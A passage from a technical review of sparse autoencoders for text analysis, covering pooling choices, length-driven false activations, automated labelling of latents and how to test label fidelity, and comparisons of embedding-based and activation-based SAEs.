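At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 GB, while a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB and fits on one ordinary graphics card. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests with Gemma 2 2B, it still recovered some known differences between datasets but did noticeably worse than Llama. Size may not be the only reason, because Gemma 2 2B also came from a different model family and had no chat training, and one of its two SAEs had only about 16,000 latents. A chat-tuned model seems the natural choice for analysing chatbot answers. Gemma Scope 2 has a chat-tuned version of every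 SAE, whereas all but one of the models covered by Qwen-Scope are base models.

**Layer.** Early layers mostly represent individual words, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 models by training a logistic regression on the codes to detect toxic texts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. Middle layers usually did slightly better than the others. Layer 50 of 80 is a little deeper than the middle. These results may not hold for subtler properties such as irony. If a suite of autoencoders covers every layer, an analyst can take a few hundred texts labelled as having or lacking a property and check which layer's codes separate the two groups best.

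A ready-made SAE can have gaps unrelated to its training. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 Goodfire latents, possibly because Goodfire had removed many features related to harmful content. An analyst looking for such content could wrongly conclude that a collection contains none. Training a new SAE avoids this problem but requires far more vectors than training an embedding SAE. Adapting an existing SAE may take less training. McDougall and colleagues made their chat versions by continuing to train the base models' SAEs on conversations, and the same approach might work for clinical notes or legal contracts.

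### Special tokens and the context limit

Language models add markers to a text, for example at its start and at the end of each turn in a conversation. The activation at the first position is often abnormally large. *Qwen-Scope* removed such outliers from its training data and found them mostly at the first token, especially with two of the Qwen3 models. An SAE not trained on such vectors may return an arbitrary code for them, and taking the maximum over all positions would then copy that code into every document's code.

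The usual remedy is to keep the start marker in the input, because the language model normally processes texts that begin with it, but to discard its code before pooling. In its SAE evaluations, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts every 128-token window with the marker and excludes special tokens from the averages. Jiang and colleagues tell the model that writes their labels to ignore activations on the end-of-turn marker. This protects the labels, but a latent that activates only on that marker will still have a positive maximum unless the analyst drops the position. All texts should also have the same formatting, because if only one group has chat markers, the codes will differ for that reason alone.

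Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. This limit came from Goodfire's online service; Llama 3.3 itself accepts much longer inputs. Truncating longer texts would remove anything that tends to come late, such as a disclaimer at the end of an answer. Splitting a text into windows and taking each feature's maximum across them covers the whole text, but the first tokens of each later window lose the context before them. Overlapping the windows reduces this loss.

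### Maximum, mean, sum or last token

The maximum is one of four common ways to combine tokens. The table shows an invented four-token message with three latents.

| | Apology | Payments | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "your" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "refund" | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "failed" | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Maximum** | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| **Last token** | 0 | 3 | 4 |

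The Llama pipeline uses the maximum to measure how strongly a property appears at its clearest point, rather than how common it is on average. Its developers did not test the alternatives thoroughly, and they acknowledge that another method would better distinguish a short text that shows a property once from a long text that shows it repeatedly.

Summing each feature's activations across tokens includes repeated weaker activations, which the maximum ignores. *Latent Terms* (2026) used token-level SAE codes for document search and found that the maximum did consistently but slightly worse than the sum, probably because these weaker activations are also evidence of what a document is about. But the sum grows with the length of the text. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean, which removes this effect but dilutes brief mentions.

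The last token's code can represent the whole text because its activation can draw on all the tokens before it. *Qwen-Scope* uses last-token codes to compare the questions in different benchmarks. These SAEs allow at most 50 or 100 active latents per token, however long the question is. But in the invented message, the last token's code no longer includes the apology. A long review can easily contain more concepts than fit into one code, and some of the code's latents may help predict what comes next.

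The best method seems to depend on the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the last token, the mean and the maximum for detecting environmental, social and governance content. The last token did best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two. The comparison used simpler detectors instead of SAEs, so it's only indirect evidence for SAEs.

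Taking the maximum, the mean or the sum gives the same binary code if the analyst then marks every positive value as present. Latent values are never negative, so all three are positive whenever at least one token activates the latent. The choice matters only if the analyst keeps the values or sets a threshold above zero. Gallifant and colleagues add up the values and count a latent as present if the sum exceeds 1. Their codes did about as well as the best versions that kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token, and took less computation. But a latent with a value of 0.1 on every token would pass the threshold of 1 in a 20-token text and fail it in a 5-token one.

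### Averaging before the SAE

These methods all encode each token and then combine the codes. An analyst can instead average the activations and encode the average, but this requires an SAE trained on averages. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this for each turn of a conversation. Much of a token's activation concerns its position and the next word, so many latents in an ordinary SAE detect single words or bits of syntax. Averaging cancels much of this detail and leaves what the tokens share. It also reduces the compute needed for training, because the dataset's 266 million tokens become only 1.58 million turn averages. Training took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

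Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested the effect of averaging more directly. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same Qwen model, with the same text and 65,536 latents each. Some took the activations of single tokens as input, while others, called Mean-Chunk SAEs, took the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE and examined ten passages that strongly activated each latent. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of the sampled latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% in the standard token-level SAE.

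Another test measured detection of backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the cases, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Another variant, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours a shared subject over exact wording. It did best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common.

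Wang and colleagues kept the model fixed, changed only the point at which the tokens are combined, and got many more high-level latents. So if an embedding SAE has more latents for broad subjects than an activation SAE, early averaging may explain part of the difference, along with any effect of the encoder's training. But the study doesn't show that chunk SAEs work better than the pipeline with Llama, because most of its tests averaged the token-level codes over tokens instead of taking the maxima, and averaging weakens concepts that appear only briefly.

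### Why long texts activate more latents

Taking the maximum means that one wrong activation anywhere is enough to mark a text. Suppose a latent activates wrongly on a proportion *p* of tokens, and that these errors are independent. The probability that a text of *n* tokens contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Tokens in the text | At least one wrong activation | At least two |
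|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 59.4% |

A latent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 tokens would be a poor one. With 121 of 65,536 latents active per token, the average latent activates on only about one token in 540, so more than half of its activations would be wrong. A better latent with *p* = 1 in 10,000 wrongly marks 0.5% of 50-token texts and 4.9% of 500-token texts. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore leaves about the same share of texts wrongly marked if the texts are ten times as long.

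A latent's errors on real texts are not independent either. It may activate on the wrong sense of a word ten times in one document and never in the next. Because these errors cluster, fewer texts are affected than the formula predicts, but longer texts are still more likely to be affected.

The effect can create a false difference between two collections. Suppose that 10% of texts in each collection contain a concept, but texts in the first are 50 tokens long and those in the second are 500. A latent with *p* = 1 in 1,000 that never misses the concept will mark about 14% of the first collection and 45% of the second. An analyst comparing a terse older chatbot with a wordy newer one could mistake this for a change in behaviour. Jiang and colleagues have a language model check proposed differences against the texts, which should catch many such errors.

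An embedding SAE with a fixed *k* avoids this problem, but it activates only *k* latents per text, so it can leave out some of the concepts in a long text.

To check whether length affects the codes, an analyst can plot the number of active latents in each text against its number of tokens. If the codes use the maximum, the plot will almost always slope upwards, partly because longer texts contain more concepts. To separate this effect from errors for a particular latent, the analyst can take texts that a careful reader has judged to lack the concept and estimate *p* directly as the fraction of their tokens that activate the latent. The analyst can also read a sample of activating passages from the longest texts. If many of them don't fit the label, errors account for much of the slope.

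There are several ways to correct for length:

- **Equal windows.** The analyst cuts all texts into pieces of, say, 50 tokens and reports the share of pieces that activate the latent. Every piece then has the same risk of error. The result describes how much of the text contains a concept, which is a slightly different quantity from how many texts do.
- **A higher threshold.** If wrong activations tend to be weak, a minimum value removes many of them. Gemma Scope 2 already has a learned minimum for each latent, but its purpose is good reconstruction, so it may not suit the analyst's concept. The analyst should set the threshold on labelled examples that include long texts.
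- **More than one token.** In the main text of their paper, Jiang and colleagues count a text only if a latent activates on more than one token, while their appendix describes the rule as at least one. The difference matters. In the table above, requiring two tokens reduces the errors at 500 tokens from 39.4% to 9.0%. Yet the errors at 50 tokens fall even faster, so the ratio between long and short texts actually gets worse. The rule also misses concepts that take up a single token, such as an emoji.
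- **Adjusting the count.** If *r* is the share of texts that a latent marks and *f* is the share it would mark by mistake at that length, the true share is (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*), provided that the latent never misses the concept. For the 500-token collection, (0.454 − 0.394)/(1 − 0.394) gives back the original 10%.

When texts in a collection vary widely in length, it is often simpler to compare only texts of similar length, or to control for length in a regression, than to estimate *f* for each latent.

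### Showing where a concept occurs

Each value in a maximum-pooled code comes from a particular token. The analyst can store that token's position with the value, which adds one number per active latent, and later use it to highlight the passage in the text. An embedding SAE can only show that a latent is active somewhere in, say, a 400-word complaint.

Seeing which words a latent activates on makes wrong labels easier to spot. One latent in the Goodfire SAE has a label about black holes but activates on the word "black". In a table of codes for internet comments, that label would make arguments about race appear to mention astronomy, but highlighting the word in the comments makes the mistake obvious.

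With activations, an analyst can also pool over part of a text while the reader model processes all of it. To study a chatbot's answers, for instance, the analyst can pass the question and answer through the reader together and take the maximum over the answer's tokens only. "Yes, that's fine" means something different after a question about parking than after one about mixing medicines, and the codes of its tokens can reflect this.

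The highlighted token marks where the latent was strongest, but the reason for the activation may lie several words earlier. Jiang and colleagues therefore mark the activating tokens when asking for a label, but tell the labelling model to look at the words before them as well. Wang and colleagues give the sentence "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as an example of backtracking. A latent for a change of plan might activate on "return", but that word alone doesn't show a change of plan. The words after the highlighted token can't be the reason, because Llama processes text from left to right. If the last sentence of a review reveals that it is sarcastic, the codes of the earlier tokens don't reflect this. To test whether a passage is responsible for an activation, the analyst can delete the passage and run the text again.

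Someone working with embeddings can find roughly where a latent is active in a document by deleting one sentence at a time, embedding what remains and noting when the latent's value drops. A complaint with 20 sentences needs 20 extra embeddings, and the method can locate a sentence at best. Wang and colleagues' chunk SAEs can similarly locate a passage but not a word. *Latent Terms* shows that finer positions don't depend on next-token prediction. It gets token-level codes from a dense retriever, an embedding model built for search, by applying an SAE to its token vectors before they are combined. This requires access to the encoder's internals, which hosted services such as OpenAI's do not provide.

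## Naming the features and checking the names

An SAE can have thousands of latents, so a language model usually writes their labels. The model can produce a plausible description even for a latent with no clear meaning, so every label needs to be tested.

### From example texts to a label

Labelling starts with a sample of texts that activate the latent and texts that activate it weakly or not at all. A language model looks for a property that the first group has and the second lacks, to use as the label. In a separate call, a model given only the label and further texts decides which texts fit. The more closely its decisions match the latent's real activations, the higher the label fidelity.

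For their embedding SAEs, Movva and colleagues show GPT-4o ten texts from the top tenth of a latent's positive values and ten from the bottom tenth. They repeat this with different samples to get three candidate labels. GPT-4o-mini checks each candidate against 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and the candidate with the highest F1 becomes the label.

Candidate labels for the same latent can differ widely in quality. One test on Yelp reviews compared ten candidate labels for each of the 20 most predictive latents. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. On held-out reviews, the 20 best labels together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the 20 worst explained 61%. For one latent, the best label was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variation by itself. The worst was about the restaurant trying to respond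 to a problem and explained only 0.3%.

Some details of the prompt also affected F1. Showing the texts as one list sorted by activation, rather than as two groups, lowered it by 0.06. Using 10 example texts instead of 20 lowered it by 0.03, while using 50 did not improve it. Writing one candidate instead of three lowered it by 0.04, while writing five raised it by only 0.01. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help, though Movva and colleagues think it might with newer reasoning models.

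The analyst can also make a label broader or narrower by changing the range of texts sampled. On the small Wikipedia dataset, texts from the top tenth gave labels that were too narrow, such as articles about Napoleon for a latent that responds to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues therefore sampled from the top fifth for Wikipedia and from the top half for bills in Congress. The right range depends on the project, and a historian of the Napoleonic Wars might want the narrower label.

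### Whole texts or marked tokens

With an embedding SAE, the labelling prompt contains whole texts, because the SAE's code does not show where in a text the concept occurs. The labelling model has to identify which of the things the texts have in common activated the latent. If the prompt contains ten reviews that all happen to praise sushi, the label may mention sushi even though the latent responds to praise for any food. Including sushi reviews that activate the latent only weakly would expose the mistake.

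With an activation SAE, the prompt can also mark the tokens that activated the latent. Suppose several complaints resemble "I waited two hours and then they charged me twice". A model that sees only the whole texts might conclude that the latent is about slow service. Marks on "charged" and "twice" would point to the billing error.

To name a feature, Jiang and colleagues prompt a language model with ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't. In the activating texts, they put double angle brackets around every token where the feature has a positive value. They ask the model for the most specific and concise property that only the marked texts share, and tell it to give one unified property, not a list. They also ask for a full sentence beginning "This document", which a judge can later apply to whole texts.

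*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* crops each text to a short snippet around the token with the strongest activation. This can cut off the context that explains the activation, such as a question asked several paragraphs earlier. The paper puts brackets only around tokens whose activation is above 10% of the latent's highest value in the corpus. Without this threshold, a faint activation would be marked the same way as the strongest one.

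### Weak activations

The test used for HypotheSAEs treats weakly activating texts as negatives, so a label that passes it describes what makes the latent strongly active. This suits an analyst who keeps the latent values, but a binarised code counts every positive value as present. Suppose a latent activates strongly on reviews that report food poisoning and weakly on other reviews that mention an upset stomach. The label "reports food poisoning" would do well in the test, but the binarised code would count both groups of reviews.

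If the analyst plans to binarise the codes, the test should include weak activations as positives. The detector study sorts texts into several bins from weak to strong activation, plus one for inactive texts. Using only the label, a model predicts the bin of each of 50 texts. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true bins, so to score well, a label must help the model distinguish weak from strong activations as well as active from inactive texts.

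### How much predictive power a label can lose

An analyst selects a latent because it predicts an outcome, but then reports the label. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two. Let *Z* be 1 if a text activates the latent and 0 otherwise, let *Ẑ* be 1 if the text contains the labelled concept, and let *Y* be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation score is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without activation:

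$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

The label's score *S*(*Ẑ*) has the same form, with *Ẑ* in place of *Z*. The bound is

$$S(\hat{Z}) \geq S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating texts that contain the concept. The infidelity term δ is zero for a perfect label and grows as either measure falls.

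Suppose a latent has a separation score of 0.30 and the lower of precision and recall is 0.90. Of all texts, 94% do not activate the latent, and at least as many lack the concept. Then

$$\delta = \frac{1 - 0.90}{0.94} \approx 0.106$$

and the label's score is at least 0.30 − 0.106, or about 0.19.

At most a tenth of the texts with the concept don't activate the latent, and at most a tenth of the texts that activate the latent lack the concept. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the two groups' average outcomes can differ by at most 0.10, which gives the numerator. The mismatched texts also affect the average among the remaining 94%, but they are a small part of that much larger group, so the denominator adds only about 0.006 to account for them.

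The precision in the formula has to come from the whole corpus, because a test with equal numbers of activating and other texts can make it look much too high. For example, a label that matches 90% of activating texts and wrongly matches 10% of the others has a precision of 0.90 in a balanced test. But in a corpus of 1,000 texts where only 60 activate the latent, the label matches 54 of those 60 and 94 of the other 940. Its precision is then 54/148, or 0.36, and δ rises to about 0.75. Subtracting this from 0.30 gives a negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing.

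Even then, the label may still predict the outcome, because the bound is a worst case. The final test in HypotheSAEs doesn't depend on the bound, since it measures the label's own association with the outcome on held-out texts. An analyst who reports counts straight from the latents has no such check and needs to estimate precision from an ordinary sample of the corpus.

### Reader size and unfamiliar text

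Goodfire's ready-made labels come from chatbot conversations, but an analyst may want to use them on biology abstracts. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues examine how accurate labels remain across corpora and whether a larger reader model improves them.

They compare the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B with one for Llama 3.1 8B. As far as they know, the two SAEs have the same architecture, dictionary size and training data. The test uses 1,000 texts from each of three corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection that includes Wikipedia and StackExchange), biology abstracts, and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. They sample 100 latents that are active in more than 10% of a corpus. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether each label applies to each text, and they use F1 to measure how well these judgements match the latent's activations.

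They ran this test in two versions. The first used new labels, each written from ten activating and ten non-activating texts in the corpus under study. With these labels, the 70B reader had a significantly higher median F1 than the 8B reader on GPT-5's answers, but the two did about equally well on the Pile and the abstracts. The second version kept Goodfire's fixed labels and measured how well they transferred to each corpus. Over the whole comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that the larger reader does better on text related to the SAE's training data and similarly elsewhere. For biology abstracts, a larger reader may therefore use more compute without giving better labels.

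The test included only latents active in more than a tenth of the texts, so the scores do not measure how good the labels of rarer latents are. F1 tends to be higher for common latents. If a latent is active in half the texts and an unrelated label applies to half the texts, F1 is 0.5 by chance. If both rates are 10%, it is 0.1. A difference in median F1 between two readers could partly come from one sample having latents that are active in more texts.

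Other results from the same study suggest that relabelling helps. After Jiang and colleagues relabelled every latent using texts from the Pile and chatbot conversations, their search results improved on datasets similar to those sources. One latent in their study of OpenAI models was originally labelled as poetic descriptions of natural phenomena. Its new label, describing objects and settings as if they could act, would apply to far more role-play stories. Relabelling needs about 20 texts and one model call per latent, so an analyst can relabel every latent that appears in the results.

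The activating and non-activating example texts should come from comparable sources. To study changes between OpenAI models, Jiang and colleagues relabelled 50 latents with activating answers from GPT-5 and non-activating answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A general difference between the two models, such as formatting, could then end up in a label even if it is unrelated to the latent. Taking both sets of answers from GPT-5 would avoid this.

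Training the SAE on relevant text may also leave more information in latents with reliable labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* removes every latent whose label scores below 0.7. On one test of machine-written text, removing them lowered the detector's F1 from 88.9 to 80.9 with ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. With SAEs fine-tuned on texts from the detection task, F1 stayed at 92.2. Both versions used the same reader model, so the difference does not come from the reader.

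### The claim that embedding SAEs are easier to interpret

The 2024 workshop abstract *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for embedding SAEs than for activation SAEs. It gives no figures and does not specify the corpus, the dictionary sizes, the scoring test or whether both kinds of SAE processed the same texts.

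The abstract reports the same scaling laws, feature splitting and feature families as the longer study by O'Neill and colleagues, so the claim is probably about the same or very similar SAEs. These would have at most 12,288 latents and labels scored on whole abstracts.

If the activation SAEs were instead scored on individual tokens, their task was harder. Suppose an embedding latent is active on abstracts about dark matter. The label "dark matter" is enough to identify most of them. An activation latent might be active only on the word "halo" in such abstracts. The same label would identify the right abstracts but not the right token, so its token-level score would be low.

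The corpus and the dictionary size could also favour the embedding SAEs. Abstracts from one field are short and similar in form, so they differ mostly in subject, which is easy to name. Activation SAEs often have much larger dictionaries, which tends to make labels less reliable. The claim may still be right, especially for broad subjects, but a matched test is needed to show that embeddings give better latents.

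### Labelling random directions

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) applies one labelling procedure to several sets of features from the same activations, which come from running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on plans for clinical trials. The first set is latents from Goodfire's SAE at layer 19. The second is dense neurons, which are the activation's 4,096 coordinates with negative values set to zero. The third is a random dictionary, which multiplies the activation by an untrained matrix of random directions. This matrix is the same size as the SAE's encoder, so both produce 65,536 features.

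Shen keeps the 24 strongest features per token for the SAE and the random dictionary, and the 2 strongest neurons per token, which is about the same fraction of the total. One sparse regression then selects the features that best predict whether a trial will finish or stop early, and another selects those that best predict the number of participants.

For each selected feature, a language model reads six passages where the feature is strongest and six where it is inactive, then proposes two labels. A second set of passages is used to choose between them. On a third set, a model uses only the chosen label to separate ten active passages from ten inactive ones. The label passes if the Matthews correlation is at least 0.7, which allows up to three errors in the 20 passages. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The standard test uses passages with the strongest activations,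 and a harder test also includes passages with weak activations.

| Task and test | SAE latents | Dense neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion, standard | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Trial completion, harder | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Number of participants, standard | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Number of participants, harder | 16% | 7% | 7% |

SAE latents have the highest pass rate in every row, but most of their labels fail. Including weak activations roughly halves the pass rate for the same latents, which shows how much an interpretability score depends on the test. The difference between latents and neurons is not statistically significant in the last row, where the regression selected only 28 neurons.

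The random dictionary uses the same reader, layer, number of features and labelling procedure as the SAE, so none of these alone can explain the SAE's higher pass rate. The control also shows that the labelling model does not describe every large set of sparse features equally well. The remaining explanation is the SAE's learned encoder, above all its directions.

A judge that tossed a coin for each of the 20 passages would make three or fewer errors only about 0.1% of the time, so luck does not explain why 20% of random directions pass the standard test. A random direction can overlap with directions for real concepts, and the passages on which it is strongest may then share a topic. A label that passes the standard test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a distinct concept. Passing the harder test is stronger evidence, because very few random directions do so.

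Shen also compares the features with concepts that experts had marked in the entry requirements of 1,000 trials, such as pregnancy or alcohol abuse. This check needs no written labels. For each of 167 concepts, he picks the best feature on half the trials and tests it on the other half. SAE latents detect 58 concepts with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons.

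The three sets differ much less in how well they predict outcomes. For trial completion, balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally, was 64.8% with SAE latents, 62.9% with random directions and 56.9% with neurons. The difference between SAE latents and random directions is small enough to be due to chance, so good predictions are not evidence that the features have clear meanings.

The control doesn't show whether the labelled latents reflect anything the language model learned. SAEs trained on randomly initialised models test this more directly. The results also come from one SAE at one layer and from clinical text only. The dense neurons are coordinates of a language model's activations, so the comparison doesn't test SAEs trained on text embeddings. The same control would be easy to run on embeddings, though. An analyst could multiply them by a random matrix as large as the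 SAE's encoder, keep the *k* largest values per text, and label and test the resulting features in the same way.

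## Which concepts each source recovers

Activation SAEs and embedding SAEs may differ in which properties of a text they represent with a latent, such as its subject, tone, format, language or small details. The ideal test would run both on the same texts and list the concepts each recovers. Most published tests instead compare activation SAEs with raw dense embeddings, so they give only indirect evidence about embedding SAEs.

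### Predicting latents from an embedding

An embedding SAE computes its code from the embedding alone, so if embeddings don't encode whether a text contains a web address, the SAE can't have a latent for web addresses. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested how well a text's dense embedding predicts each latent of their activation SAE.

They used 10,000 answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each latent, they trained a classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the answers to predict whether the latent was active, and tested it on the rest. They scored the classifier by average precision. To calculate this, one ranks the test answers from most to least likely to activate the latent, according to the classifier. For each answer that does activate it, one finds the share of answers up to and including that one that activate the latent, then averages these shares.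 If two answers activate the latent and they rank first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

A random ranking scores about *f*, the share of answers that activate the latent, so common latents would look easier to predict. Jiang and colleagues correct for this with

$$\mathrm{NAP} = \frac{\mathrm{AP} - f}{1 - f}$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a latent active in 2% of answers, an average precision of 0.51 gives a normalised value of 0.5.

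They also compared only latents of similar frequency with each other. Even then, some were much more predictable than others. The table gives examples.

| Share of answers that activate the latent | From the most predictable tenth | From the least predictable tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6–2.2% | Musical artists and their works; energy sources | Colours in programming or styling; attempting something |
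| 6.2–8.8% | Religious ceremonies; silver, copper or bronze | Command-line arguments; "the" before a general concept |
| 12.5–17.7% | Drugs and medications; chemical products | Web addresses; a model's knowledge cutoff date |

Jiang and colleagues read this as tentative evidence that very specific and very generic latents are harder to predict. A web address may take up only a few tokens of a long answer, and "the" before an abstract noun can occur in an answer on any subject, so neither reveals much about the answer's overall meaning. But the pattern has exceptions. Conditional statements, which are also generic, were among the most predictable latents, and commercial enterprises, an ordinary topic, were among the least predictable.

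Jiang and colleagues checked whether the least predictable latents lacked a clear meaning. They relabelled 20 latents from each end of the predictability range and tested the labels. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

If other encoders behave similarly, an embedding SAE should recover concepts like music and medicine easily, and web addresses and command-line arguments less easily. But a concept that a classifier can predict from the embedding won't necessarily get its own latent in the SAE. The classifier learns from examples of which answers activate the latent it predicts, so it can use even a weak signal in the embedding. An embedding SAE has no such examples, and a weak signal contributes little to its reconstruction error.

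A low score doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the embedding either. A latent active in 2% of answers provides only about 160 positive training examples, which may be too few for the classifier to learn how to use hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A simple classifier may also miss information that the embedding encodes in a complicated way. This limitation matters less for predicting what an SAE could do, because an SAE's encoder is simple too.

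The latents also contain errors, because taking the maximum keeps even a single wrong activation. No embedding could predict these random errors.

Jiang and colleagues also dropped latents with fewer than ten activations among the 2,000 test answers, which excludes most concepts found in less than 0.5% of texts. They used one encoder and did not run the test in reverse by predicting an embedding SAE's latents from activation codes. The results therefore can't show which concepts an embedding SAE would recover and an activation SAE would miss.

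### Latents found in embeddings

Girrbach and Akata (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that SAEs trained on embeddings find topics. They start from a topic model in which each embedding is a mixture of themes, show that finding the most probable mixture leads to the SAE's training objective, and conclude that latents are thematic components. Their method, SAE-TM, describes each latent by the words associated with it and merges latents into as many topics as the analyst wants. It produced more coherent topics than strong baselines.

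But some latents in embedding SAEs respond to specific numbers or phrasing rather than to topics. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 latents and *k* = 32 on E5 embeddings of about 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Each embedding has 1,024 dimensions. Many of the latents they list respond to subjects, such as the punk band the Ramones or storm damage. Others respond to the number 21, to phrases that introduce a quotation, or to "There is" and "There are".

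Some latents seem to respond to spelling. One responds to Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero, and another to both "Rosetta" and "Rosemont". O'Neill and colleagues suspected that spelling had a similar effect on their astronomy latents.

These examples show that an embedding can preserve wording, but they do not show how often. Shin and Kim selected the examples, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent from the ten sentences that activated it most strongly, without seeing any that did not activate it. The texts were also single sentences. "There is" makes up a large part of a five-word sentence but very little of a 400-word complaint, so an SAE trained on embeddings of complaints might have no latent for it.

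These latents are consistent with the topic model, because a mixture component can be anything that many texts share, including a phrase. The encoder and the texts, not the mathematics, determine whether the components are subjects.

Embeddings of short sentences also preserve who did what to whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. A list of topics could not distinguish this sentence from "the chef will see the actor", but linear classifiers could identify the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the vectors of three embedding models. The same was true of the activations of three language models at the final full stop.

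Zhang and McCoy then approximated each vector as a sum of three parts, one for each word in its grammatical role. These sums explained over 90% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with over 60% in the language models' activations. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the activations fit less well because the language models weren't trained to represent the sentence in the full stop's vector. All the sentences had six words and the same structure, so the result may not extend to embeddings of long documents.

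### Word-like latents in a search model

If an embedding of a long text loses small details, the cause could be the encoder's training or the step that combines all tokens into one vector. Predicting activation latents from embeddings can't separate these causes because the activations and embeddings come from different models. *Latent Terms* offers a better test because it uses the vectors that embedding models produce before that step.

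Its SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active per token. The SAE takes single token vectors as input, so in form it is an activation SAE rather than an embedding SAE, even though the underlying models are dense retrievers, which are embedding models built for search.

Gemini 3 Pro sorted all the latents into three types. About a third were lexical, responding to a particular word such as "bridge" or "normal" in any context. About a tenth covered a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing. Most of the others covered a broad topic, such as archaeology. The researchers checked 500 of these labels by hand and agreed with all of them. The share of lexical latents shows that training for search leaves plenty of information about individual words in the token vectors.

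The researchers then searched with these latents in place of words, using BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One benchmark, LIMIT, is easy for word matching but contains many distracting attributes that are hard to fit into one vector. With Contriever's ordinary embeddings, the top 20 results contained 2.7% of the relevant documents. They contained 51% with latents from the same model's token vectors, and 95% with BM25 on the original words.

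The encoder's training is the same in both Contriever results, so training can't explain the difference. Combining the tokens into one vector probably loses some detail, but the scoring formula also changed, from cosine similarity between two embeddings to BM25 over latents. Some of the missing detail could still be in the embedding in a form that cosine similarity does not use.

If so, an SAE trained on the combined vectors might recover it, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. The SAE in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* takes the combined vectors as input. *Latent Terms* reports that search with this SAE was substantially worse than search with the original embeddings, even though the SAE was trained on the collection being searched.

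Latents still work better for search when the source model was trained for it. Search results were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents ranked near the top. On 15 standard search datasets, latents from Contriever averaged 0.474, compared with 0.415 for its ordinary embeddings. Latents obtained the same way from BERT, an older language model not trained for search, averaged only 0.245. For Nomic, a stronger embedding model, latents improved the score only from 0.521 to 0.526, so the large gap on LIMIT doesn't mean that ordinary embeddings are poor at most searches.

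### Clustering by subject or style

Clustering shows which differences between texts dominate a representation. Jiang and colleagues binarise the codes from their Llama SAE, then measure the similarity of two texts as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If one text activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 4, their similarity is 2/4. A standard algorithm then groups texts with high similarity. To cluster by a chosen property, an analyst can keep only the latents whose labels are close to a description of it.

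They applied this to 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They compared the result with ordinary dense embeddings and with an instruction-tuned encoder, which takes a request along with the text. The request was to represent the solutions for clustering by reasoning style.

As a test of the clusters, a language model assigned each solution to one of them based only on the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model put back into it. With three clusters, guessing would give about 33%.

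| Representation | What the three clusters contain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embedding | Problems about time and speed; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Instruction-tuned embedding | Problems about time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Filtered SAE code | Solutions using "first" and "then"; using "so" and "since"; giving direct calculations | 75%, 55%, 73% |

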